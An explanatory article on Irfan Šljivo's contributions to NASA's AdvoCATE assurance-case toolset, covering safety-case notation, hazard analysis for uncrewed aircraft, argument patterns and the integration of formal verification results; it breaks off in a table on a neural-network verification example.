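# Irfan Šljivo's work on NASA's AdvoCATE assurance-case toolset

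## What is AdvoCATE, and what was Šljivo's part in it?

AdvoCATE, short for Assurance Case Automation Toolset, is software for writing, checking and maintaining assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai led its development for years at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Irfan Šljivo, a computer scientist who trained in Sarajevo and Sweden, joined the work later. His papers at Ames deal with how to bring the results of mathematical verification into an assurance case and how to keep checking a case's assumptions once the system is running.

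### Assurance cases and why regulators want them

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, maintains the standard for the diagrams that AdvoCATE draws. That standard, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that something will work as intended for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Because the use and environment are part of the claim, a good case for flying a small drone over empty desert does not justify flying it over a town.

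Regulators can often manage without such an argument for established technology. Airliner software has detailed guidelines, known as DO-178C, which set out the objectives a developer must meet and the records that show it has met them, so an applicant who follows them has already done most of the persuading. A new kind of aircraft may have no such guidelines, or only ones that assume a pilot on board. The regulator can then set an acceptable level of risk and leave the applicant to show how the design achieves it, which an assurance case can do. Denney, in *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which uses safety cases in approving the operation of uncrewed aircraft and in "performance-based regulation", which sets outcomes and leaves the method open. However, someone at the regulator must judge the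 argument, which is harder than going down a checklist, and a persuasive argument can still be wrong.

After a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations. The UK Ministry of Defence then adopted them too, according to *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, NASA's 2020 announcement of AdvoCATE. Their use later spread to rail, nuclear power, medical devices and civil aviation.

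### The notation

These documents can get long. Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, mention a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance that runs to about 200 pages. In that much prose, a reader easily loses track of which evidence supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from work at the University of York in the early 1990s, lays the argument out as a diagram instead. Four nodes from Denney and Pai's example, an aircraft battery system, are enough to show the idea.

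| Node | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal: a claim, drawn as a rectangle | Failures of the lithium-polymer battery system are acceptably tolerated |
| S1 | Strategy: the reasoning that links claims, drawn as a parallelogram | Argument over identified failure modes |
| G2 | Subgoal: a narrower claim | Short circuits in the battery system are eliminated |
| E1 | Evidence: a pointer to a document or result, drawn as a circle | Short circuit analysis |

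The arrows point down the page from G1 to E1, but support runs in the opposite direction. The analysis supports the claim about short circuits, which in turn supports the claim about battery failures in general. The strategy linking the two claims is to consider the known kinds of failure one at a time.

These four nodes leave the argument incomplete, because batteries can also overheat uncontrollably. Denney and Pai's full diagram has a further subgoal about this "thermal runaway", marked with a hollow diamond to show that nobody has yet argued for it. It also has a second strategy, which appeals to a spare battery and depends on an assumption, stated in a separate node, that the spare fails independently of the main battery. If one cold night can disable both, the strategy fails. The main benefit of the notation is that a reviewer can point to the exact node where this happens. Drawing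 an argument in GSN does not make it true, as the SCSC standard points out, so somebody still has to read the short circuit analysis.

AdvoCATE adds a definition of these diagrams precise enough for a program to work on. Denney and Pai treat an argument as a triple ⟨*N*, *l*, →⟩, where *N* is the set of nodes, *l* is a family of labels giving each node its type, description, metadata and status, and → is the relation that connects one node to another. The software can then check the argument's structure, flagging loops, in which a claim ends up supporting itself, and arguments with two top-level claims. The definition is stricter than the SCSC standard in places. The standard allows one goal to support another directly, while Denney and Pai require a strategy in between, though the tool can allow a direct link with a warning.

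Users can also write their own checks. A useful one tests whether every goal eventually leads to evidence. When Denney and Pai ran this check on part of an argument for an uncrewed aircraft, the argument failed, and AdvoCATE listed the goals that still lacked support.

AdvoCATE checks an argument's structure but places almost no restriction on the text inside the nodes, so an argument can pass every structural check and still be nonsense. The authors chose this because engineers write their claims in ordinary language. Other researchers have tried encoding whole arguments in formal logic.

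### From diagram editor to toolset

Denney, Pai and Pohl published the first paper on the tool, *AdvoCATE*, in 2012. They complained that existing programs left engineers to build safety cases by hand, which was slow and expensive. AdvoCATE was a set of plug-ins for Eclipse, a widely used programming environment, and was built around a graphical editor. It could exchange files with three rival tools. It could also convert a proof from AutoCert, a program that proves properties of software, into a piece of argument and attach it to a marked node of a manually drawn diagram. AdvoCATE was therefore designed from the start to use formal verification (mathematical proof or exhaustive checking that a program has a stated property) in assurance cases. In 2012 Šljivo was just beginning a doctorate in Sweden.

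The same paper proposed measuring how complete an argument is. If *C* is the number of claims and *C*<sub>D</sub> the number that end in evidence, then coverage is *C*<sub>D</sub>/*C*. In the full battery diagram, only one of the three claims, the one about short circuits, rests wholly on evidence, so coverage is one third. A flimsy analysis raises coverage as much as a thorough one. Denney, Pai and Pohl cautioned that such a number summarises the state of a case and needs interpretation before it amounts to an assessment.

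By the time of the 2018 journal paper, Denney and Pai had added a way to fill in argument patterns (reusable templates) automatically, ways to collapse a large diagram into a smaller one, and a query language for extracting only the part a given reader needs. The last two features met a practical need, since one argument they cite, for an uncrewed aircraft, had more than 500 elements.

The tool then grew beyond arguments. The version that NASA announced in September 2020 also handled hazard analysis, safety requirements, evidence and the overall arrangement of a system's safety measures, and recorded the links among them. The announcement credits Denney and Pai, both then employees of the contractor KBR, and names nobody else. Denney said their motive was that they had written safety cases themselves and "found that they are a lot of work". Denney also said that neither of them had evaluated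 a safety case submitted by someone else, and that they wanted advice from people who had.

Both also hoped AdvoCATE would take in information from operations and update the safety case during a mission, so that people would not approve the case and then forget it. Šljivo later worked on that problem too.

### Šljivo's route to Ames

Šljivo took bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Sarajevo, with a master's thesis on neural networks for voice recognition, and then a doctorate at Mälardalen University in Sweden. *Irfan Šljivo*, a profile in the Bosnian academic directory Akademski imenik, describes the subject of the doctorate as "safety contracts" that let engineers reuse software components from one safety-critical system in another.

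A contract in this sense states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A braking controller might guarantee a response within 50 milliseconds, provided that speed readings arrive every 10 milliseconds. The guarantee still applies when the controller is moved to a new vehicle, as long as someone confirms that the new vehicle's sensors are fast enough. Šljivo wanted to reuse the paperwork along with the component. Certification is expensive, and if the contract records why engineers trusted a component, they can reuse some of the old safety argument.

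The publication list at Mälardalen University shows how the idea developed. In 2014 Šljivo, Barbara Gallina, Jan Carlson and Hans Hansson published a paper on generating fragments of safety arguments from contracts. Šljivo's licentiate thesis (a Swedish degree partway to the doctorate) on reusing safety case material followed in June 2015. His doctoral thesis, *Assurance Aware Contract-Based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, came out in September 2018. This work closely resembles AdvoCATE in that both groups wanted software to produce pieces of a safety argument from existing engineering data, though Šljivo's group started from contracts and the AdvoCATE group from proofs and hazard tables.

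Šljivo now works for KBR in the Robust Software Engineering group at Ames, the same group as Denney and Pai. The profile gives no starting date, but the Mälardalen list ends in March 2020 and Šljivo's first paper with Ames researchers came out in 2021. The move was probably around 2020, though publication dates are only a rough guide. AdvoCATE was already several years old by then in any case.

### Who did what

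The clearest statement of Šljivo's place on the project is a slide from *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* (Brat, 2025), a talk on the centre's tools for assuring autonomous systems. Guillaume Brat of Ames gave the talk in April 2025 at the closing workshop of a NASA research programme. On the slide, he names three researchers for AdvoCATE, Denney, Pai and Šljivo, and lists their subjects as assurance cases and dynamic safety cases, which stay in use during operations. The slide doesn't show how the three divided the work.

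The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *AdvoCATE* page, which acknowledges support from the US military research agency DARPA, lists ten contributors, including Denney, Pai and Jonathan Menzies, but not Šljivo. The page is undated and may well describe an earlier period. The opening pages of NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022) list no authors.

That leaves the papers, and their author lists vary a good deal:

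- *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), a case study of an inspection rover, is by Hamza Bourbouh, Marie Farrell, Anastasia Mavridou, Šljivo, Brat, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher.
- *Guided Integration of Formal Verification in Assurance Cases* (2023) is by Šljivo, Denney and Menzies.
- *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (2024), which links an assurance case to the software that operators use to supervise a vehicle, is by Šljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, with neither Denney nor Pai among them.

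Šljivo is the first author of the second and third papers. His page in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, listed no joint paper with Pai as of May 2024. The page is incomplete, since it omits the 2024 paper, but at least some papers from a long-running collaboration would probably appear there.

Pai and Šljivo also advised colleagues on hazard analysis. In *Supporting Hazard Analysis for Wildfire Response Using fmdtools and MIKA*, Andrade, Hulse and colleagues (2022) thank them for discussions that helped refine several of the report's concepts. The report uses two other Ames tools, one that simulates faults and one that searches old incident reports, to study what can go wrong when crews and aircraft fight a wildfire. The acknowledgement is thin evidence, but it shows that Šljivo's advice reached beyond the papers.

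Denney, Menzies and Pai were meanwhile pursuing dynamic assurance independently. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023), they told a meeting of software certification specialists that they were working on safety performance indicators and on updating the assurance case. Šljivo contributed particular methods for formal verification and dynamic safety cases, set out in particular papers, but should therefore not be credited with introducing either to AdvoCATE.

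### Availability and users

Anyone who wants to try AdvoCATE has to ask for it. The list of tools in Brat's slides labels it open source but gives Denney as the contact, whereas every other tool with a plain "open source" label has a web address. The newest notice, SCSC's *Tools* (2025), is a directory of GSN software last updated on 30 May 2025, and it also gives Denney as the contact. It lists AdvoCATE as supporting core GSN and the extensions for patterns and for splitting a large argument into modules, but doesn't mention the standard's newer extension for recording challenges to an argument.

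As for users, NASA reported in 2020 that companies in aerospace, self-driving cars, medical devices and cybersecurity had requested the tool, and that the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had received briefings. Brat's 2025 list is longer:

- **Industry:** "many" companies, of which it names only Boeing, plus Boeing Australia
- **NASA:** the Science Mission Directorate, the agency's independent software verification programme, and ACERO, a project on aircraft in wildfire response
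- **Other government bodies:** the FAA and DARPA
- **Universities:** several in the United Kingdom, unnamed

This list, headed "Impact", gives no detail of what any of these organisations did with AdvoCATE. An entry could refer to a regulator that has seen a demonstration or a team that maintains a live safety case in the tool every week. DARPA helped fund the work.

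## How does AdvoCATE turn a hazard analysis into a safety argument for an uncrewed aircraft?

AdvoCATE stores a hazard analysis as structured data and copies that data into argument templates. Engineers still have to find the hazards, choose the controls (measures that prevent a hazardous event or limit its consequences) and produce the evidence. Denney, Pai and colleagues developed these methods.

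Brat's 2025 slides include a small example in which an uncrewed aircraft encounters a light aircraft. Denney and Pai (2017) had already used it in *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance* to show the whole process from system description to evidence.

### The hazard log

The process starts with a description of the operation, covering where the aircraft will fly, how high, who controls it and who else uses the airspace. Engineers use this to work out what could go wrong, and record each hazard in the hazard log, a table that also lists causes, consequences, controls and risk levels. The encounter takes up two rows because it has two possible outcomes.

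| Consequence | Severity | Likelihood | Initial risk | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near midair collision | 2 (hazardous) | Probable | 2B | Detect and avoid, flight termination | 2D |
| Midair collision | 1 (catastrophic) | Probable | 1B | The same | 2D |

"Detect and avoid" means spotting other aircraft and keeping clear of them. Flight termination means deliberately ending the flight before it endangers anyone else. Residual risk is the risk that remains with these controls in place.

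Each risk level combines a number for severity with a letter for likelihood. The 2018 paper by Denney and Pai lists five grades of each, and the slide's codes match these grades if both scales run from worst to best.

| Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | A: Frequent |
| 2: Hazardous | B: Probable |
| 3: Major | C: Remote |
| 4: Minor | D: Extremely remote |
| 5: No safety effect | E: Extremely improbable |

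The initial levels are right, and so is the residual level for the near miss, which the controls have made extremely remote. But the slide also gives 2D for the collision, which implies that the controls make a midair collision less severe. Some controls do reduce severity, but detect and avoid only makes collisions rarer. Any that still happen are just as catastrophic, so the entry should probably read 1D. The 2017 slides have the same 2D, so the apparent error has persisted for more than seven years. It is harmless in an illustration, but in a real log it would understate the risk of the worst outcome.

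### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows how the encounter comes about and at what point each control acts, which a row in a table doesn't. It has a hazardous event in the middle, causes on the left, consequences on the right and controls in between. In *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, Clothier, Denney and Pai draw one for a series of NASA flight trials in California.

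The event in the middle is a loss of safe separation between an uncrewed aircraft and a conventional one. Its two causes are the uncrewed aircraft straying out of its assigned airspace and another aircraft entering that airspace. The consequence is a midair collision. An independent means of aborting the flight guards against intruding aircraft, and emergency procedures deal with straying. The pilots' safety actions appear on both sides of the event, since a pilot can act to keep the aircraft apart or, once they are too close, to prevent a collision.

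Engineers can also use the diagram to estimate residual risk. Each control has an integrity, which Denney defines as the probability that it performs its safety function under the stated conditions. The probability that a cause leads to the middle event is the probability of the cause multiplied by the probability that every control in its path fails. Where two paths lead to the same event, the calculation adds their probabilities and subtracts the probability that both occur.

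To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose another aircraft intrudes on 1 flight in 100. The two controls against this are an avoidance manoeuvre, which fails 1 time in 10, and a flight abort, which fails 1 time in 20. Suppose also that the uncrewed aircraft strays on 1 flight in 1,000, and that the emergency procedures fail 1 time in 50.

- Intrusion: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005
- Straying: 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002
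- Either: 0.00005 + 0.00002 − (0.00005 × 0.00002) ≈ 0.00007

About 7 flights in 100,000 would then lose safe separation. The calculation continues in the same way through the controls on the right to the collision.

This arithmetic assumes that the controls fail independently and that the causes are independent too. If the manoeuvre and the abort both rely on someone watching the same radar display, one frozen screen can make both fail. At worst, every failure of the abort coincides with a failure of the manoeuvre. Both then fail together 1 time in 20 instead of 1 time in 200, and the risk from intruders is ten times higher. Clothier and colleagues therefore write a separate argument that surveillance and avoidance are independent, based partly on differences in their implementation and data. They also warn that a simple numerical model of a bow-tie sacrifices accuracy for convenience.

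A real operation needs several such diagrams. In *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside combine them into a safety architecture, which they use to assess risk across the whole operation. The diagrams can overlap. An intrusion is a cause in the diagram above, but engineers can also put it in the middle of a new diagram and look for its causes. The same radar may also act as a control in several places, which is easy to miss when the diagrams are drawn separately.

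### From controls to evidence

Each control leads to safety requirements, which state what the control must do. In the 2017 slides, ground-based surveillance must adequately detect and track intruders. This includes tracking them by radar and tracking them in the "cone of silence" above the radar, where its beam doesn't reach. The operators' display must also give them an adequate picture, so it needs calibration and pre-flight checks.

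The argument starts from the claim that operations are safe. The claim below it is that all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated. The argument divides this claim by phase of flight and then by hazard, down to the encounter with the light aircraft. Claims about the controls and their requirements come next, and evidence such as test results and operating procedures is at the bottom. AdvoCATE keeps an evidence log with the type, version and status of each item, so a reviewer can see when a claim rests on a pending result.

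### Traceability and queries

On the tool's web page, Denney and colleagues describe a single "integrated assurance model" that holds the hazards, requirements, arguments, bow-tie diagrams and verification results. Links between these items let a reader trace the encounter to the radar, the radar's requirements, the claims about them and the test report, or work back from the test report to the encounter.

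Users can also tag the nodes of an argument and then search by tag and position. One query in the 2018 paper finds every claim with a "regulation" tag, together with everything beneath it. Suppose a team has instead tagged its claims with the controls they concern, and then replaces the radar. A query of the same form would be:

`isGoal & hasAttribute(control(radar)) | isBelow(isGoal & hasAttribute(control(radar)))`

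The bar in the middle means "or". The first half finds the claims about the radar, and the second half finds the reasoning and evidence beneath them, some of which may describe the old radar. Claims higher up also depend on the radar, so the engineer follows the links upwards to see which hazards the change affects.

When Denney and Pai ran the regulation query on part of a real argument, it returned two fragments, and neither yet included any evidence. The query depends on tagging, so a search for the radar will miss a claim that relies on it if nobody has tagged or linked that claim. In 2018 a query could cover only one argument at a time and couldn't search the linked hazard log.

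### Argument patterns

An argument about one hazard is easy enough to write by hand. Doing it for hundreds is tedious, and the reasoning hardly changes from one to the next. With an argument pattern, an engineer writes that reasoning only once. Patterns in the 2018 paper have features that ordinary arguments lack:

- **Parameters** are named gaps in the text, each with a type, as in "Hazard {h :: string} is mitigated".
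- **Repetition** lets part of the pattern occur several times, within limits written on the link. A hazard might need at least one control, for example.
- **Choice** offers alternative branches, with limits on how many to use. One pattern lets the author develop a claim about a hazard through smaller hazards, through causes or through mitigations, or through any combination of these.

A pattern may also contain a loop, so that a hazard can break down into smaller hazards, and those into smaller ones still. The loop must have an exit, because a finished argument can't contain a loop.

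A small pattern for the example needs five nodes:

1. Goal G1: Operation {o} is acceptably safe
2. Strategy S1: Argument over each hazard
3. Goal G2: Hazard {h} is mitigated (one or more)
4. Strategy S2: Argument by control {c} (one or more for each hazard)
5. Goal G3: Requirement {r} holds

The data for these gaps go into a table that Denney and Pai call a P-table. Each row holds the values for one path through the pattern, plus a join point, the place in the existing argument where the new piece attaches. NASA's slide includes a second hazard, a stall, but leaves its controls blank, so the airspeed limit and requirements below are invented.

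| Row | Join point | {o} | {h} | {c} | {r} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Survey flight | Encounter with light aircraft | Detect and avoid | Radar tracks intruders |
| 2 | G2, encounter | | | Flight termination | Operator can end the flight |
| 3 | G1, survey flight | | Stall | Airspeed limit | Autopilot stays above stall speed |

The algorithm works through the table from top to bottom:

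1. Start with an empty argument.
2. Take the next row and put its values into the gaps, which produces a fragment of argument.
3. Attach the fragment at the row's join point. Row 1 has no join point, so its fragment becomes the start of the argument.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rows remain. Row 2 adds a second control under the encounter, and row 3 adds the stall under the existing strategy S1.

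The result is this argument:

- Survey flight is acceptably safe
  - *Argument over each hazard*
    - Encounter with light aircraft is mitigated
      - *Argument by detect and avoid*
        - Radar tracks intruders
      - *Argument by flight termination*
        - Operator can end the flight
    - Stall is mitigated
      - *Argument by airspeed limit*
        - Autopilot stays above stall speed

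There are now ten nodes instead of five. A second pattern can then link each requirement to evidence. Denney and Pai report that colleagues at Ames used this method to generate an argument of well over 2,000 nodes from more than 500 requirements for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft.

According to NASA's *User Guide*, the user right-clicks an open pattern, selects "Instantiate" and picks a spreadsheet file, and AdvoCATE opens the finished argument in a new tab. When the hazard analysis changes, an engineer can generate the argument again from the new data. Writing the pattern is the hard part. It has to capture the reasoning behind a particular kind of table, so a team whose hazard table has different columns needs a different pattern.

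### What the automated checks can establish

Each time the user saves a diagram, AdvoCATE checks its structure for loops, competing top-level claims, duplicate identifiers and pattern nodes with missing parameters. The user decides whether to treat each kind of failure as an error, treat it as a warning or ignore it.

Denney and Pai's worked example shows that a well-formed argument can still be wrong. Its hazard table, for an aircraft called the Swift, lists a switch that sticks open but gives no mitigation for it. The generated argument therefore contains an unsupported claim that this fault "is managed", which a check for unsupported claims can detect. The same table labels the requirement for locking fasteners RF.166, but the P-table labels it RG.166, and the generated argument uses the second label. This is probably a slip in preparing the example. But because the argument is well formed,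 no structural check would detect that it cites a requirement missing from the hazard table.

A hazard that nobody thought of is worse, because it leaves no gap to find. If the team forgot about crop-dusting aircraft, the table has no row for them and the argument has no claim about them. To cover this possibility, the argument in the 2017 slides includes an explicit assumption, "HazID complete and correct", meaning that the team identified every hazard and described each one properly. Reviewers can then see what to question, but somebody who knows the local airspace still has to check it.

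The checks also cannot determine how much evidence is enough. They can confirm that the claim about the radar leads to a test report, but an engineer has to judge whether ten test flights were sufficient and whether any involved an aircraft as small as the ones that fly nearby.

### Use on real aircraft

The Swift was the first of the group's three main applications. Denney, Pai and Pohl chose it mainly because Ames was developing it, which gave them easy access to the aircraft and its developers (*Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, 2011). One hazard was an unexpected nose-down pitch during descent and landing, which could destroy the aircraft and damage the runway. The argument relied on the pilot's ability to override the avionics, limits on speed and rate of descent, and a pre-flight inspection of the control surfaces. The team wrote the system-level argument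 by hand and generated the lower-level part from proofs about the software. They produced a fragment of a preliminary safety case for research, and it appears never to have gone to a regulator for approval.

MIZOPEX, a NASA Earth science mission in 2013, did need approval. It flew an uncrewed aircraft called Sierra off the coast of Alaska, through both US and oceanic airspace, and used air defence radar to detect other traffic. The main hazard was again a midair collision. The 2018 paper takes apart a detect-and-avoid argument for flights through a transit corridor into international airspace, and this is very probably the MIZOPEX argument. Its controls are mostly procedures:

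- The aircraft may enter the corridor, or leave it for international airspace, only when radar shows no intruder in the monitored area.
- Operators issue official notices about the flights and broadcast regular warnings on the local radio frequency.
- Nearby airports add a warning to their automated information service.
- The aircraft carries a transponder that reports its altitude.

Denney and Pai used AdvoCATE to divide this argument into separate modules for detection, avoidance, the hazards of the detection system itself and the phases of flight. They don't say how much of the version submitted to the FAA came from the tool. The FAA approved the case, which they describe as the first civil safety case to gain approval.

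The risk-informed safety case by Clothier and colleagues draws on a third operation, the California trials behind the bow-tie diagram above. NASA was developing a traffic management system for small uncrewed aircraft and wanted to fly a fleet of them up to 700 feet above the ground, partly beyond the pilots' sight. The area was sparsely populated but had power lines, railways and several small airports nearby. Light aircraft there might not carry working transponders, and some agricultural aircraft were known to cross the site. The two main hazards were a midair collision and a crash onto people or buildings. Controls included ground-based radar, avoidance manoeuvres and the independent flight abort.

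Clothier and colleagues contrast this with gas pipeline inspections in Queensland. The hazards there were much the same, but the area was so large that ground-based radar was probably impractical. The operator therefore needed other controls and couldn't reuse the California safety case unchanged.

Denney and Pai wrote the safety case for the California trials. They used bow-tie diagrams for the main risk assessments and structured arguments for the critical controls, where the regulator wanted more assurance. The case passed the regulator's evaluation, and NASA received permission to fly beyond the pilots' sight. AdvoCATE produced the diagrams in the paper by Clothier and colleagues. The paper also proposes a five-level framework that runs from the safety of the whole operation down to individual controls. The approved case didn't use this framework, so the approval supports only the combination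 of bow-ties and selected arguments.

Sources differ on what made this a first. According to the 2017 slides, it was the first approved civil safety case for using ground-based detect and avoid to fly beyond the pilot's sight in US airspace. According to Denney's 2024 slides, it was the first flight of any kind beyond the pilot's sight that the FAA approved there. The narrower 2017 claim is safer, because the 2024 slides also count MIZOPEX among the flights beyond the pilot's sight, and part of that mission was in US airspace.

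The most recent application, and the least clear, is ACERO, the wildfire project on Brat's list of users. ACERO is developing ways to manage airspace so that remotely piloted aircraft can work on fires around the clock, according to NASA's *Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations Project*. NASA says the project builds on the traffic management project behind the California trials, which may be how ACERO came to use AdvoCATE. There seems to be no public account of which hazards ACERO analysed with the tool or whether the work produced a safety case.

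## How can a formal verification result become evidence in an assurance case?

A mathematical proof can serve as evidence in an assurance argument, just as a test report can. The proof supports a claim only if the engineers used the proof tool within its limits and the property they proved matches the claim.

Suppose a tool proves that an autopilot never commands a height above 120 metres, and the safety case claims that the aircraft never flies above 120 metres. The proof alone does not establish the claim, because the altimeter could read low, a gust could lift the aircraft past its commanded height, or someone could have changed the autopilot since the proof. *Lifting Formal Proof to Practice via an Assurance Case* describes this gap between a mathematical model and the working system. The gap is particularly apparent in systems with sensors and actuators, which have to cope with wind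 and temperature. The paper proposes using assurance cases to bridge it, since an argument can present a proof together with its assumptions.

### Turning a proof into an argument

By 2012, AdvoCATE could attach AutoCert proofs to an argument. Denney and Pai generalised the idea a year later in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*. They objected that most assurance cases only cited a tool's result, so a reviewer could not tell why the result was trustworthy or whether it suited the claim. They wanted the case to also include the reasoning behind the result.

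Their example is a claim about the Swift's autopilot: that the code computing the aileron control variable during descent is correct. The process has four steps:

1. The engineer restates the claim in AutoCert's input language.
2. AutoCert analyses the source code and generates verification conditions, which are logical statements that must be true for the claim to hold.
3. Automated theorem provers try to prove each condition.
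4. AdvoCATE uses the output to fill in an argument pattern, and attaches the finished argument to the original claim.

A reviewer can now follow the claim about the ailerons down to individual proofs. The pattern also has a branch for human inspection of requirements that AutoCert can't break down further.

However, Denney and Pai had hard-coded AdvoCATE's connection to AutoCert, and its link to a second tool, IKOS, was only preliminary. They also acknowledged that they had not yet addressed the argument about the tool itself. If AutoCert had a bug, AdvoCATE would turn the faulty output into an argument as detailed as one based on correct output.

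### The inspection rover

Šljivo's first published work on this problem at Ames was *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, written with Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues. It describes a rover designed to explore a square grid indoors, visit every unusually hot spot, avoid obstacles and recharge when necessary. The team invented the rover for the study and never fully implemented it, so the safety case was interim.

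Their hazard analysis in AdvoCATE identified 25 hazards. The top two were losing the rover and finishing the inspection too early. The analysis led to three main requirements: the rover must not run out of battery, must not hit an obstacle, and must visit every reachable hot spot. The team wrote these and the more detailed requirements under them, 28 in all, in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA requirements tool that translates such sentences into logic.

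The battery requirement shows how the design and the proof are connected. Before setting out for the next hot spot, the rover checks whether it has enough charge to get there and then to the charger. If the hot spot is six moves away and the charger is another five, it needs enough charge for eleven moves. If it has less, it goes to recharge first. It therefore always arrives at a hot spot with enough charge left to reach the charger, provided that each move uses as much power as the designers expected.

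Most of the verification used CoCoSim and Event-B. CoCoSim translates a design from Simulink, a widely used engineering program, into a form that the model checker Kind2 can analyse. Event-B is a method for modelling a system with sets and proving properties of the model.

| Property | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | CoCoSim and Kind2 | Proved in under 20 seconds |
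| The rover visits every reachable hot spot | CoCoSim and Kind2 | Proved in minutes for a 3 × 3 grid and in hours for 4 × 4; timed out on larger grids |
| The rover never hits an obstacle | CoCoSim and Kind2 | Not proved |
| Planned paths never cross a known obstacle | Event-B | Proved |
| The planner chooses the shortest path | Event-B | Proved |

The first three are properties of the whole system. To prove them, Kind2 assumes that each component meets its own requirements and checks whether the system requirement follows. The team then had to verify the components separately, using Kind2 for the part that chooses the next destination and Event-B for the path planner.

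Kind2 struggled with larger grids because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. The record of which cells the rover has visited can take 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 values on a 3 × 3 grid, 65,536 on a 4 × 4 grid and more than 33 million on a 5 × 5 grid. An Event-B proof can avoid this growth by reasoning about sets without listing their members. The requirement about obstacles, for example, is:

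∀*p*, *x* · *p* ∈ *PlanSet* ∧ *x* ∈ *p* ⇒ *x* ∉ *Obs*

No plan the planner produces includes a location in the set of obstacles. The proof does not depend on the size of the grid. Bourbouh and colleagues report that Kind2 timed out on some properties that they could verify in Event-B, which is their main reason for using both tools.

Even after the Event-B work, the proof that the rover visits every hot spot covers only grids up to 4 × 4. Attempts on larger grids did not finish even after several days. The obstacle proof still covers only the planner. If the vision system misses a chair, the chair is not in *Obs*, and the planner can send the rover into it without violating the proved property. The team had no CoCoSim model of the vision system, so they could not prove that the whole rover avoids collisions.

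### Joining the results in AdvoCATE

AdvoCATE generated the outline of the rover's safety argument from the hazards, requirements and evidence. For each system requirement proved with CoCoSim, the team then added four claims:

- The formal version of the requirement means the same as the English version.
- CoCoSim's results are trustworthy.
- The versions of the design in the different tools agree with one another.
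- The verification result is valid for this design, given what it assumes about other components.

The second claim addresses the question Denney and Pai left open in 2013. The team supported it partly by arguing that the translation from Simulink into Kind2's input language is correct. For the first and third claims, the team relied heavily on people to compare the English requirements with the formal ones and check by hand that the designs matched. The alternative would have been to build a translator between each pair of tools and show that every translator was correct.

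The fourth claim matters because part of a specification can change from something the tool proves into something it assumes. One requirement is that the rover choose the charger as its destination whenever the recharge flag is on. When such a requirement concerns only a component's inputs, the conversion from FRET turns it into an assumption. A proof about that component then shows only what happens if the rover meets the requirement, and another part of the assurance case has to show that it does.

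The team also changed the design to suit the tools. They replaced (*x*, *y*) coordinates with single numbers, which the tools could handle more easily, and made the battery level an explicit output so that Kind2 could analyze it. Some requirements could not be formally proved. For example, everything depended on the rover knowing its own position, which the team could check only by physical testing.

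Four experts did the work, covering safety, requirements, Simulink verification and robot verification. The safety expert carried out the hazard analysis and led the work on the safety case. Bourbouh and colleagues don't name this person, but it was probably Šljivo. The longer NASA report, *Integration and evaluation of the AdvoCATE, FRET, CoCoSim, and Event-B tools* (2020), has four authors, and the other three had published in the other areas, Bourbouh on CoCoSim, Mavridou on FRET and Farrell on verifying robots.

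Combining the results took intensive cooperation among the four, who had to uncover each tool's implicit assumptions. Few engineering teams have an expert available for each of their verification tools. The four described their work as largely ad hoc and called for a more systematic way to gather the information.

### A contract for each tool

Šljivo, Denney and Menzies proposed such a system in their 2023 paper. It is for engineers who need a verification tool but aren't experts in it, and it starts with a specification of the tool in four parts:

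- **Inputs:** what the user gives the tool
- **Outputs:** what the tool returns
- **Assumptions:** what must be true of the inputs
- **Guarantees:** what the outputs then establish

This specification has the same form as the component contracts in Šljivo's doctoral work, but it describes a verification tool instead of a braking controller. It has blanks for the particular inputs and outputs. The user uses it as a guide before the analysis and afterwards as a checklist to see whether they respected the assumptions and whether the guarantees hold.

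The second part of the method is a generic argument pattern for assuring the use of a tool. An engineer refines the pattern for a particular tool, and AdvoCATE then fills it in automatically each time someone uses that tool.

In 2013, Denney and Pai wrote that a general version of their approach would need a description of each tool's inputs and outputs. The 2023 method adds explicit conditions for using the tool correctly. These conditions are particularly useful for a tool that returns little more than "yes" or "no", because there may be no readable chain of reasoning to turn into an argument.

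### An example with a neural network

For example, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used Venus, a verifier for neural networks, on an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. The network receives eight numbers: the aircraft's position (two coordinates), heading and speed, and the same for another vehicle. It estimates the probability of a collision, and if this exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and tries again.

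The property to prove is local robustness. Take a situation *x*<sub>0</sub> that led to a collision in simulation, and let every input vary by up to *ε*. The network's estimate *f*(*x*) should never fall below the threshold:

for all *x* with ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ *ε*, *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.75

The table shows how a generic pattern could become an argument about this network. Its wording is illustrative, but the facts about Venus and the network come from Kouvaros and colleagues.

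| Generic claim | Refined for Venus | Filled in for one use |
|---|---|---|
| Property {p} holds | Network {n} gives an allowed output for every input in {X} | The landing network's estimate stays at or above 0.75 near this collision |
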